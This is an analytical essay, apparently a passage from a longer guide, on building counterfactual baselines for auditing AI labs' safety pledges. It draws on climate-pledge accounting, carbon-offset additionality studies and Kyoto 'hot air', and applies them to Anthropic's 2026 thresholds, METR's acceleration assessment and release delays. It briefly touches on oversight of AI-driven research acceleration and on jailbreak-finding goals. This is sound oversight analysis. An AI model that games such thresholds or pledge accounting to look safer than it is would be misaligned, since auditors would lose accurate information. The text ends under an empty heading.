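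Worldwide, the conditional parts of climate pledges add relatively little. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2025) estimated that fully implementing all pledges would lead to up to 2.3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with 2.5°C under the unconditional pledges alone and 2.8°C under current policies. The gap between current policies and unconditional pledges (0.3°C) was therefore larger than the further reduction that depended on outside support (0.2°C). The unconditional pledges left 2030 emissions about 20 billion tonnes above a 1.5°C pathway, and the conditional pledges would have closed only about 2 billion tonnes of that gap.

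UNEP's October 2026 report is more pessimistic. It projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, reports that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 and that the latest pledges would reduce this by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. Even with the conditional pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest pathway that still returns to 1.5°C, and 6 billion above one that stays below 2°C.

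The UN's climate secretariat published its own count a week later. Press Trust of India's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports a cut of 6 percent from 2019 levels, or 9 percent with the conditional elements, so a third of the larger cut is conditional. The secretariat's percentages look much smaller than UNEP's partly because the two bodies measure from different years. Anyone who compares two labs' announcements without checking where each one starts can be misled in the same way.

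### When the number changes but the conduct doesn't

UNEP's 2026 report also found that the gap between countries' pledges and their policies had apparently narrowed. This was largely because the United States had left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with projections from American policies. A country can therefore close its gap by withdrawing its pledge, whereas breaking the pledge would widen it. Mail & Guardian reports that there was little overall progress without this change in the calculation.

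The same could happen with AI labs. If a lab deletes a pledge it was failing to keep, its record improves. An auditor should therefore keep the old pledge in the table, with its withdrawal date, and report the result both with and without it.

Changes in method also affect the estimates. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement in projected warming to updated methods, and expects the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The following year's outlook was worse, partly because researchers had revised their estimates of past emissions upwards, according to a report author cited in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The secretariat's estimate also fell, from 10 percent to 6. The earlier figure included the United States and relied on modelling for the many pledges that had not yet arrived, according to Geo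 News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

In 2026, UNEP changed its benchmark. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) explains that the old pathways to 1.5°C assumed that emissions would start falling around 2020, which they didn't. UNEP replaced them with pathways that begin in 2025 and allow temperatures to overshoot 1.5°C before coming back down. This reduced the gap in 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion. The 9 billion tonne difference is the result of years of delay, and the new gap excludes it because nobody can cut those emissions any more.

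UNEP had a good reason for this, since it makes little sense to measure countries against a pathway that no longer exists. It also showed the old pathway in the same chart and noted that the new one requires faster annual cuts. A lab that revises a danger threshold or a deadline could do the same. If it publishes only the new figure, the auditor should calculate the old one.

### Turkey's 21 percent

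A target can be unconditional and still require very little. In 2015, Turkey pledged to cut its emissions by "up to 21 percent" from business as usual by 2030, in words that ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Turkey’s emissions* quotes from the official submission. ("Up to" is worth noticing. Taken literally, a cut of 1 percent would satisfy it.)

Turkey's submission projected 2030 emissions of 1,175 million tonnes without new measures and 929 million with them, according to *Pledges and targets* (2019) by Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies. Enerdata's *Turkey aims to cut its GHG emissions by 21% in 2030* reports that the higher figure was 173 percent above the 2012 level, which implies that 2012 emissions were about 430 million tonnes. Emissions could therefore more than double between 2012 and 2030 even with the promised cut.

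Turkey expected its emissions to rise by about 5.7 percent a year for eighteen years and promised to limit the rise to about 4.4 percent a year.

Turkey revised the pledge in 2022. Reuters' *Turkey boosts greenhouse gas emission reduction target for 2030* (2022) reported that the target had risen from 21 to 41 percent and that emissions would peak by 2038 at the latest. But when Turkey formally submitted the new target in April 2023, it kept its 2015 projection of 1,175 million tonnes, as Climate Action Tracker notes. By then, actual emissions were far below the path to that figure. Enerdata's *Türkiye’s updated NDC increases its GHG emissions reduction target for 2030* puts them at 467 million tonnes in 2020.

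| | Million tonnes | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2012 | about 430 | −8% |
| Emissions in 2020 | 467 | |
| Business as usual in 2030, as projected in 2015 | 1,175 | +152% |
| Target for 2030, set in 2015 | 929 | +99% |
| Target for 2030, revised | 695 | +49% |

Steady growth from 430 to 1,175 million tonnes would have put Turkey's emissions at about 672 million tonnes in 2020. Its actual emissions were 30 percent lower, so Turkey was already further below its baseline, in percentage terms, than its first pledge required for 2030.

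An auditor could build another baseline by assuming that emissions kept growing at their 2012 to 2020 rate of about 1 percent a year. Emissions would then reach about 518 million tonnes in 2030, or 56 percent below the official projection. If so, meeting a target of 41 percent below the official projection would require no effort, and emissions could be another 177 million tonnes higher without missing it.

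Turkey has a fair case too. The Republic of Turkey's *Intended Nationally Determined Contribution* reports that the economy grew by 230 percent between 1990 and 2012 and that energy demand was rising by 6 to 7 percent a year. Given that history, a forecast of 5.7 percent growth in emissions was not absurd. The Paris Agreement asks developed countries for absolute cuts but only encourages developing ones to move towards them over time, so a target that allows for growth is within the rules. The years to 2020 also included a currency crisis and a pandemic, and some of the slower growth may be due to climate policies, for which Turkey deserves credit. Emissions have picked up since, and Daily Sabah reports that Turkey had the second-largest increase of any country in 2025.

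These points justify the original forecast better than they justify the decision to keep it. By 2023 the government had eight more years of data, and the old projection made the new target look far more demanding than it was. *The Second NDC of Turkiye* (Republic of Türkiye, 2025) calls the 41 percent target "ambitious". The government's latest pledge, a headline cut of 42 percent, also relies on a reference scenario, according to Little Bunker (2025).

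Turkey set the baseline for its own pledge, and a lab does the same when it describes what it would have done without its pledge. Even an honest lab may remember its earlier plans as more reckless than they were. An auditor should ask for forecasts and plans written before anyone proposed the pledge, and prefer them to later recollections.

When a country's target is weaker than what its current policies would achieve anyway, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) uses the policy level instead, so that weak targets don't inflate projected warming. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet all their 2030 and 2035 targets. Meeting the targets would therefore lower projected warming by only about 0.1°C.

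The pledges may still have achieved something, because some of the policies in the baseline may exist because of them. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* notes that projected warming under current policies has fallen from just under 4°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement to just under 3°C, although changes in method make the figures hard to compare. Auditors of AI labs will face the same problem. After a few years of safety frameworks, a lab's ordinary practice may include habits that its first framework created, and an auditor who uses that practice as the baseline would give the framework no credit for them.

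### Rebuilding the baseline afterwards

Carbon credits provide much better evidence about baselines, because there are thousands of projects and researchers can compare them with places that had none. A credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have kept out of the atmosphere. The buyer can count that tonne towards its own target. The number of credits is:

Credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

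The developer usually proposes the baseline, and each tonne added to it gives the developer another credit to sell. An outside auditor checks the calculation, but the developer chooses and pays that auditor.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2025) studied wind farms in India, some of which had sold credits through the Clean Development Mechanism. This United Nations scheme let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. To qualify, a developer had to argue that the project would not go ahead without the credits.

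The researchers collected data on 1,350 wind farms, with and without credits. They looked for farms that had received credits despite having better commercial prospects than farms built without them. If the weaker farms were worth building without credits, the stronger ones probably were too. The researchers estimate that at least 52 percent of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have existed anyway. The method catches only the obvious cases, so the true share could be higher.

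A developer could reply that two wind farms with similar prospects on paper may differ in ways the data don't show, such as a land dispute or an expensive loan. Such differences probably explain some of the cases, but they would have to explain a great many to justify the scheme.

Carbon credits can increase emissions when they are issued for reductions that would have happened without them. If a power company buys 100 credits and emits 100 extra tonnes, but 52 of the credits come from wind farms that would have been built anyway, total emissions are 52 tonnes higher than if nobody had traded. The closest equivalent in AI would be a lab that relaxed one safeguard because it had promised another that it was going to introduce regardless.

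In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder, Sills and colleagues (2023) examined forest projects that sell credits for trees that people would supposedly have cut down otherwise. The developers had mostly based their baselines on past deforestation in the surrounding region.

The researchers instead used *synthetic controls*. For each project, they took a pool of similar forest areas without a project and gave each area a weight, so that the weighted average matched the project area's record of deforestation before the project began. They then followed this average forward as an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares and the project area loses 600. The developer claims to have saved 400. If the synthetic control loses 650, the project has saved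 only 50, and seven eighths of the claim came from the forecast. (These figures are invented.)

The study covered 26 projects in six countries. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Under the developers' baselines, 18 projects with enough information could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020. Only an estimated 5.4 million of these, about 6 percent, represented reductions that would not have happened without the projects.

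Verra, which certified most such projects, objected that synthetic controls miss the local causes of deforestation. For example, a forest beside a new road faces different pressures from one that looks similar in satellite data. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable forest data, which produced unstable and badly matched controls, and had made calculation errors that biased the result against the projects. They also objected to condemning more than a hundred projects based on about two dozen.

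The objections about matching are worth taking seriously, because a synthetic control is also an estimate, and a poor match can be as misleading as a developer's forecast. But other methods also find that developers exaggerate, though less dramatically. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared small plots of forest inside 40 projects with similar plots elsewhere and found a real benefit, with deforestation 47 percent lower inside the projects in the first five years. Verra has since changed its rules so that developers of new forest projects work from deforestation data that Verra supplies instead of choosing their own, presumably because the choice made a difference.

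*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that had not earned credits. The projects accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued, or almost a billion tonnes. Less than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions.

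| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No statistically significant reduction |

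The 16 percent isn't a fair estimate for every credit on sale today. The researchers could assess only project types that had already been studied, and many of the projects followed rules that certifiers have since tightened. West also co-wrote the paper, so it is not entirely independent of his earlier results. The differences between project types are more useful. A wind farm earns money by selling electricity, so an investor may build one without credits. Companies have no financial reason to destroy HFC-23 unless someone pays them to or a law requires it, so these projects were much more likely to depend on the credits.

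The same reasoning should help with labs. Like the wind farm, monitoring that also catches bugs or security that also protects trade secrets might have happened without a pledge. A pledge is more likely to have caused a delay that costs revenue and brings the lab no other benefit, which is closer to destroying the waste gas.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found a problem even with the waste gas projects. Some Russian plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it, which raised their own baseline. A lab could raise its baseline just by announcing an aggressive release schedule, then claim credit for softening it.

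### Hot air

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, mostly relative to their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine received limits equal to their 1990 levels. But their heavy industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and their emissions were already far below those levels when they signed. They could comply by doing nothing, and the treaty allowed them to sell their unused allowances, which critics called "hot air".

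Suppose a country emitted 100 tonnes in 1990, has a limit of 100, and now emits 65. It can sell the unused 35 tonnes to a country that would otherwise have had to cut its emissions by that much. The buyer can then emit those 35 tonnes, and both countries still comply fully, so both would get a perfect score in a count of promises kept.

There was an argument for giving Russia a generous emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty could take effect only if enough large emitters ratified it, and after the United States refused, it could not do so without Russia. A tighter limit might have meant no treaty. People who negotiate pledges among AI labs may face the same choice. They could reasonably let a reluctant lab in on easy terms, but they should not count meeting those terms as a reduction in risk.

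An AI lab starts with a surplus if it pledges a minimum below what it already does. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections leaves no surplus because it covers the full current level, although the company was already meeting it on the day it was made. The promise may still usefully prevent backsliding, but an auditor shouldn't count the protections themselves as its effect.

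Labs have no market in which to sell surplus risk reduction, but Anthropic's conditional promise to match careful rivals' *overall* risk reduction would let it use a surplus in one area to offset a shortfall in another.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

The climate calculations work because all emissions can be expressed in one unit. A tonne from a Turkish power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from an Indonesian forest, so emissions can be added, traded and subtracted from a baseline. Safety measures have no common unit, and nobody knows how many days of delay are worth one better security control, or how to subtract a missed evaluation from a successful one. An auditor can measure a shortfall in days or in the share of training runs that a lab monitors, but can't combine these into a total.

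Researchers also measure emissions, though imperfectly. UNEP estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, with a margin of error of 5.5 billion, which is too wide to show whether emissions rose or fell that year. Auditors of AI labs have even less to work with, because many safety measures leave no public trace and often only the lab that promised them could measure them.

Estimating how much a lab's safety measures reduce harm is harder still. Climate scientists can estimate the warming that emissions will cause and say how confident they are. As Jendrischik explains, UNEP's 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below. No comparable model estimates the probability of catastrophe given a lab's safeguards. Labs' safety efforts also may not add up the way emissions cuts do. If five countries cut their emissions and a sixth doesn't, the five cuts still help,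 but one lab's unguarded model could undo much of what five careful labs achieve.

The statistical methods don't transfer well to AI labs. West and colleagues could draw on many forest areas without a project, and Calel and colleagues on hundreds of wind farms without credits, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. Nearly all of them have made safety pledges, and they watch and copy one another, so a lab without pledges would be a poor guide to what a lab with pledges would have done without them. A baseline for a single lab has to rely on other evidence, such as its own earlier conduct.

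A lab may also have less incentive to inflate its baseline than a carbon project developer does. The developer earns money for each extra credit, while a lab gains mainly reputation and perhaps some relief from regulators. But carbon markets issued hundreds of millions of credits for reductions that didn't happen, even with certifiers, published methods and rival researchers using satellite images.

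When the party being judged sets the baseline, it usually sets it too generously, so an auditor who has to start from an AI lab's own account should expect additionality to be lower than the lab claims. The carbon studies don't show how much lower it would be for AI, so it would be a mistake to assume, for instance, that 16 percent of the safety measures labs announce are additional.

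## Building a business-as-usual baseline for a lab

Dario Amodei described Anthropic's baseline to CNBC on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. He said AI had made it possible for a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour to go 200, and that Anthropic was choosing to go 90 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Anthropic has slowed down by 110 miles an hour if the baseline is 200, but sped up by 30 if it is 60.

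The business-as-usual baseline is how fast Anthropic would have gone without a pledge. On the same figurative scale, that might be 120 or 180 rather than 200, the most it could do with the tools, because a company without a pledge still has to test its models, obey the law and find enough chips. Sixty isn't quite the right baseline either, because that was Anthropic's speed before it had the tools.

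### Six candidates

An auditor can approximate what a lab would have done in at least six ways.

| Baseline | What the auditor needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's plan from before the pledge | A dated schedule or budget | Plans are often optimistic, so an ordinary overrun looks like restraint |
| The lab's own past trend | Several earlier, comparable models | The trend may have been about to change anyway |
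| Comparable labs over the same period | Their dates for the same steps | They may have copied the lab, or taken advantage of its delay |
| The legal minimum | The laws and the dates they take effect | Many labs would do more than the law requires without a pledge |
| Commercial self-interest | What each measure costs and earns the lab | A critic can find a selfish motive for almost anything |
| Outside constraints | Government orders, or evidence of a shortage | The lab may present a forced delay as a choice |

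A dated plan is the most direct evidence for a baseline. On 19 February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It met the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic had set the goal almost seven months before Amodei's September call for a slower pace, so the call could explain at most the 87 days by which Anthropic beat its target. Even that seems too much to credit to the call, since Anthropic had warned in February that progress on this problem would be hard to predict.

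Labs' plans also slip, so a baseline should include the usual overrun. Suppose a lab schedules 30 days of testing before each release but usually overruns by 12. If testing takes 60 days after the lab makes a pledge, the fair baseline is 42 days, so the pledge added 18 days, not 30. An auditor should therefore ask for both the schedule and the lab's record of keeping to its schedules. Similarly, Anthropic's six-week training delay in autumn 2026 means little unless somebody outside the company can see the original timetable.

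The lab's past trend is useful when there is no plan to look at. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But it was already holding back finished models. In early November, METR described three unreleased models, the oldest of which Anthropic had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic may never have meant to sell that model, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that without the pause it would have released each model as soon as it was ready.

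A baseline based on past trends can also understate a lab's restraint. If AI tools now let a company finish a model in three months instead of six, but it still releases one every six months, it appears to show no restraint compared with its past trend, even though it has given up half the releases it could have made. Amodei's comparison with 200 miles an hour is sensible in this respect.

Commercial self-interest is harder to use. A lab that withholds a model from customers loses revenue, but it can still use the model for research. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These were informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but a lab might still rationally delay selling a model while using it internally. A company about to list its shares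 also has a reason to avoid a safety scandal, and once it has listed, shareholders will press it for profits.

Self-interest therefore gives a lab reasons to act either way, so an auditor may choose the motive that suits their opinion of the lab. A good check is whether companies in the same position but without the pledge did the same thing.

### Comparing the lab with its peers

Suppose a lab took 30 days to release a finished model before making a safety pledge, and 60 days afterward. Over the same period, the average at comparable labs without the pledge rose from 30 days to 50. A *difference-in-differences* estimate subtracts the comparable labs' 20-day increase from the lab's 30-day increase, leaving 10 days.

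| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with the pledge | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Comparable labs | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Difference | | | 10 |

The pledge gets credit for 10 days, not 30. Something else, such as longer tests or stricter customers, slowed everybody down by 20.

This calculation assumes that, without the pledge, the lab's delay would have risen by as much as its peers' did. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. An auditor can't test it directly, but can check whether the delays moved together over the previous few models. If the lab's delay was already growing faster than its peers', that earlier trend probably explains part of the 10 days.

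With so few labs, the estimate depends heavily on a debatable choice about which ones count as peers. Suppose four peers all started at 30 days and now take 35, 45, 55 and 65, an average of 50. If the auditor excludes the fastest as not comparable, the average rises to 55 and the credit falls from 10 days to 5. Excluding the slowest instead lowers the average to 45 and raises the credit to 15 days, three times the credit from excluding the fastest.

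The dates are also a problem. Release dates are public, but a lab can decide for itself when a model is "finished", and outsiders often don't learn that a model exists until months later.

### When the peers are copying

The comparison fails if the peers slowed down because the lab did. Suppose only 5 of their 20 extra days came from longer tests, and they added the other 15 to match the lab. Without the pledge, every lab would have taken 35 days. The pledge then added 25 days at the lab that made it (60 − 35), but the difference-in-differences estimate is still 10. In general:

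Estimate = true effect on the lab − effect on its peers

10 = 25 − 15

The more a pledge influences peer labs, the smaller its estimated effect. If all the peers had copied the lab in full and also taken 60 days, the estimate would be zero.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the peers would have taken 50 days but cut this to 40 to win customers from the slower lab. The estimate is now 20 days, twice the true effect, and the auditor would be crediting the lab with 10 days that came from its rivals speeding up.

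An auditor can look at the order of events, the wording, and what the followers said at the time to tell copying from coincidence. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators came within about a day of Anthropic's commitment and referred to it, so it is hard to explain as coincidence.

The history of frontier safety frameworks is less clear. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would encourage others, and it lists "example-setting" among its ways of promoting its recommendations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said only some of these hopes had come true. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and that lawmakers in California and New York later put the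 idea into law. Anthropic was certainly first, but METR and the Seoul summit also played a part.

### Crediting an example once

It would be unfair to give a lab no credit for setting an example, since a pledge's most useful effect may be to change what other companies do. But the companies that follow its example will want credit for the same days.

In the example above, the pledge added 25 days at the lab that made it and 15 at each of its four peers, or 85 in all. Suppose an auditor credits the lab with all 85, then audits the peers and credits each of them with its 15. The total is now 145 days, which is 60 too many because the peers' days have been counted twice.

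It is safer to keep two columns and add up only the first.

| | Days added by its own conduct | Days it prompted at other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with the pledge | 25 | 60 |
| Four peers together | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | Not added |

The Paris Agreement deals with the same problem by requiring a *corresponding adjustment*. A country that sells an emissions cut to another country must add those tonnes back to its own account, so that only the buyer can count them.

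The second column should also allow negative numbers. A lab that earns credit when others copy its safeguards should also lose credit when they copy its retreats. thezvi argues that Anthropic made later coordination harder, both among labs and between labs and governments, by walking back its promises. Nobody has measured that harm, so an auditor should probably describe it in words instead of inventing a number of days.

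### What the law requires anyway

Credit for a voluntary measure should stop where a legal duty starts. Several safety measures that were once voluntary have crossed that line.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how companies can comply. Illinois's SB 315 becomes part of the legal minimum only when its duties bind the labs.

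| Measure | Where it is now a duty | From |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | California, then New York | January 2026, January 2027 |
| Following the published framework | California | January 2026 |
| Publishing a summary of risk assessments with a new frontier model | California | January 2026 |
| Publishing and justifying major changes to the framework within 30 days | California | January 2026 |
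| Reporting serious safety incidents | EU, California (usually within 15 days), then New York (within 72 hours) | August 2025, January 2026, January 2027 |
| Assessing and reducing the most serious risks of the largest models, and protecting them from theft | EU | August 2025 |
| Waiting a fixed number of days before releasing or using a model | None of the three | |
| Giving embedded evaluators access close to an employee's | None of the three | |

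Much of what Anthropic promises unconditionally now falls partly under these laws. For instance, it promises a process for staff to report concerns anonymously, which SB 53 requires of large developers. Anthropic still exceeds the law in places. It publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, whereas California law allows 30 days, and its public Risk Reports contain far more than the summaries the law requires. An auditor can now credit only the part of each practice that goes beyond the legal requirement.

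The minimum differs between labs. The European code is voluntary, though signing it is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable by criteria they have set in advance. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. When a signatory holds back a model that fails those criteria, it is partly keeping an agreement with the regulator.

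SB 53 also creates a circular baseline. It requires a lab to follow its own framework, so any new pledge the lab adds to the framework becomes a legal duty. If the auditor then subtracts everything the law requires, the lab gets no credit for the pledge. The auditor should leave out of the baseline any duties that exist only because the lab wrote them down.

The document a pledge appears in also matters. Anthropic addresses its SB 53 duties in separate compliance frameworks, so a pledge that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may still be voluntary.

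A lab may adopt a practice early because a law will soon require it. For example, a lab that starts in November 2026 to report incidents within 72 hours is probably preparing for New York's January 2027 deadline. The practice is technically voluntary for those two months, but an auditor would do better to record them separately than to treat them as evidence of unusual caution.

Using the legal minimum as a baseline assumes that the lab would obey the law. SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Publicity and lawsuits probably deter such a company more than the fine does.

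### Delays that somebody else ordered

In summer 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, as Nolan reports, and restored it afterwards. Those weeks don't count as voluntary restraint, however cautious Anthropic might have been without the order, so counting the days of lost access would overstate its restraint. The same rule applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had to postpone the general release and offer the model in limited tiers because officials saw capabilities in it like those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

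Forced and voluntary delays can overlap. Suppose a lab finishes a model on day 0 and would normally release it on day 20. The government forbids its release from day 10 to day 31, and the lab releases it on day 45, citing its safety pledge as the reason for the delay. The pledge can explain at most the last 14 days (45 − 31), because the government's order would have delayed the release until day 31 anyway.

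Government orders can also distort the comparison with peers. If the government delays only the peers, their average rises and the lab under audit loses credit it may deserve. The auditor should remove the days of government-ordered delay before calculating the average.

A compute shortage delays a release just as an order does, but leaves less evidence. A lab that lacks the chips to serve a new model to millions of people has to wait, and may prefer to describe the delay as caution. Signs of a shortage include tighter usage limits on its existing products and long waits for business customers.

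METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further. A shortage is therefore less likely to explain any slowdown in Anthropic's training, though the finding doesn't show whether the company had enough chips to serve customers. Outsiders can't examine the finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

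### The baseline inside a trigger

Baselines also determine when some pledges begin to apply. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would *otherwise* have to recruit. A footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that does not change as newer models come out.

The acceleration test in the threshold for automated research uses a more complicated baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the best past rate without much help from AI. The past rate must be measured over at least three generations of models.

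Suppose Anthropic's best past rate, before AI contributed much, was 10 points a year on some index of capabilities. (The figures are invented.)

| Case | Rate now without AI tools | Actual rate | Rate needed | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a normal pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| AI doubles a pace that has halved for other reasons | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| More staff and chips do much of the work | 15 | 22 | 30 | No |

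The July 2026 revision made clear that the second case does not count, because overall progress is level. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and whatever is slowing research may continue to offset the help from AI.

This is a reasonable way to judge whether capabilities are about to take off, but a poor way to judge how much of the research now depends on AI systems that people may not fully understand. In the second case, half of all progress comes from AI, just as in the first.

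The choice also makes the trigger sensitive to factors unrelated to the models. Suppose a chip shortage had halved the pace, and then it ends. The rate without AI returns to 10, the tools double it to 20, and the lab crosses the threshold almost at once, with the same models and safeguards. A lab that had waited because of the lower reading would have little time to prepare.

Voluntary restraint can have the same effect as a shortage. If Anthropic slows its own training, its overall rate of progress falls and may stay below the threshold that would activate its promises to delay. This isn't a problem while the slowdown lasts, since those promises are meant to slow progress. But once the company speeds up again, it could claim that it had never crossed the threshold.

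The choice of years in the baseline matters as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval extends well below and well above the threshold of 2. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate from Anthropic was about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9, so an outsider who could see only the released models would have got a lower figure.

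The baseline period, which thezvi gives as March 2024 to October 2025, included a faster stretch. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025. If so, the rate during that stretch could count as the "fastest" past rate, provided the stretch lasted three generations. If the whole period averaged 10 points a year, the fast stretch reached 12, and progress is now 19, the acceleration is 1.9 measured against the whole period but only about 1.6 measured against the fast stretch.

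People with access to the same evidence reached different conclusions. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report, as Zinner explains, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, concluded from its later findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

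Anthropic then settled the matter in an unexpected way. In a filing with the US stock market regulator on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the threshold met. The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. (Zinner's newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change in the filings.)

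Using expectations lets a lab act before it has proof of an acceleration, when waiting may make its response too late. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and Anthropic admitted in the filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

An auditor with enough access can check a past rate, while a forecast depends on the lab's own judgment. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry about helping others go faster is serious,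 but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to tell how close the call was or whether a different baseline would have reversed it.

The determination appears to meet the first half of the condition in each of Anthropic's two promises to delay, which is that Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model. Whether the second half is met still depends on its rivals.

### Report a range, and fix it early

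No single baseline is reliable enough to use alone. An auditor should calculate several and publish them all. For the lab that took 60 days to release its model, the results might look like this:

| Baseline | Days without the pledge | Days the pledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable labs | 50 | 10 |
| Commercial self-interest | 45 | 15 |
| The lab's plan, plus its usual overrun | 42 | 18 |
| Past trend (20, 25 and 30 days for the last three models) | 35 | 25 |
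| Comparable labs, corrected for copying | 35 | 25 |

The pledge added between 10 and 25 days, depending on the baseline. Publishing the average of 18.6 days as the answer would be a mistake, because the baselines are competing accounts of what would have happened, not repeated measurements of one quantity. Adding another version of the peer comparison would change the average without adding any evidence.

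The range excludes the legal minimum. No law requires the lab to wait at all, so using this baseline would attribute all 60 days to the pledge. This is a useful upper bound, but hardly anyone believes the lab would have released the model untested on the day it was finished. The range also excludes forced delays, which the auditor should subtract before calculating anything.

The auditor also has to choose the baselines before knowing the outcome. An auditor who chooses afterwards can report 10 days if they distrust the lab or 25 if they admire it, and defend either figure honestly. Before the lab finishes its model, the auditor should publish the list of baselines, the labs that count as peers, the sources for each date, and the rule for handling surprises such as a government order. If a baseline has to change later, the report should give the result under both the old and new versions.

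An auditor who examines a pledge after the lab has carried it out already knows roughly how it turned out, so they can't choose baselines without that knowledge. The best substitute is to use only plans, trends and forecasts that people wrote down before the pledge, and to state that the baselines were chosen late. If the resulting range of estimated effects includes zero, the auditor should report that the evidence can't show whether the pledge changed anything, even if the lab did everything it promised.

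## A worked audit of the slowdown measures of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and its second part on 30 November. Between August and November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each held back some training or a release. They acted before any auditor had set a baseline for them, so the ranges in this audit are wide. The audit's cut-off date is 3 December 2026.

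### What Anthropic promised and what it recommended

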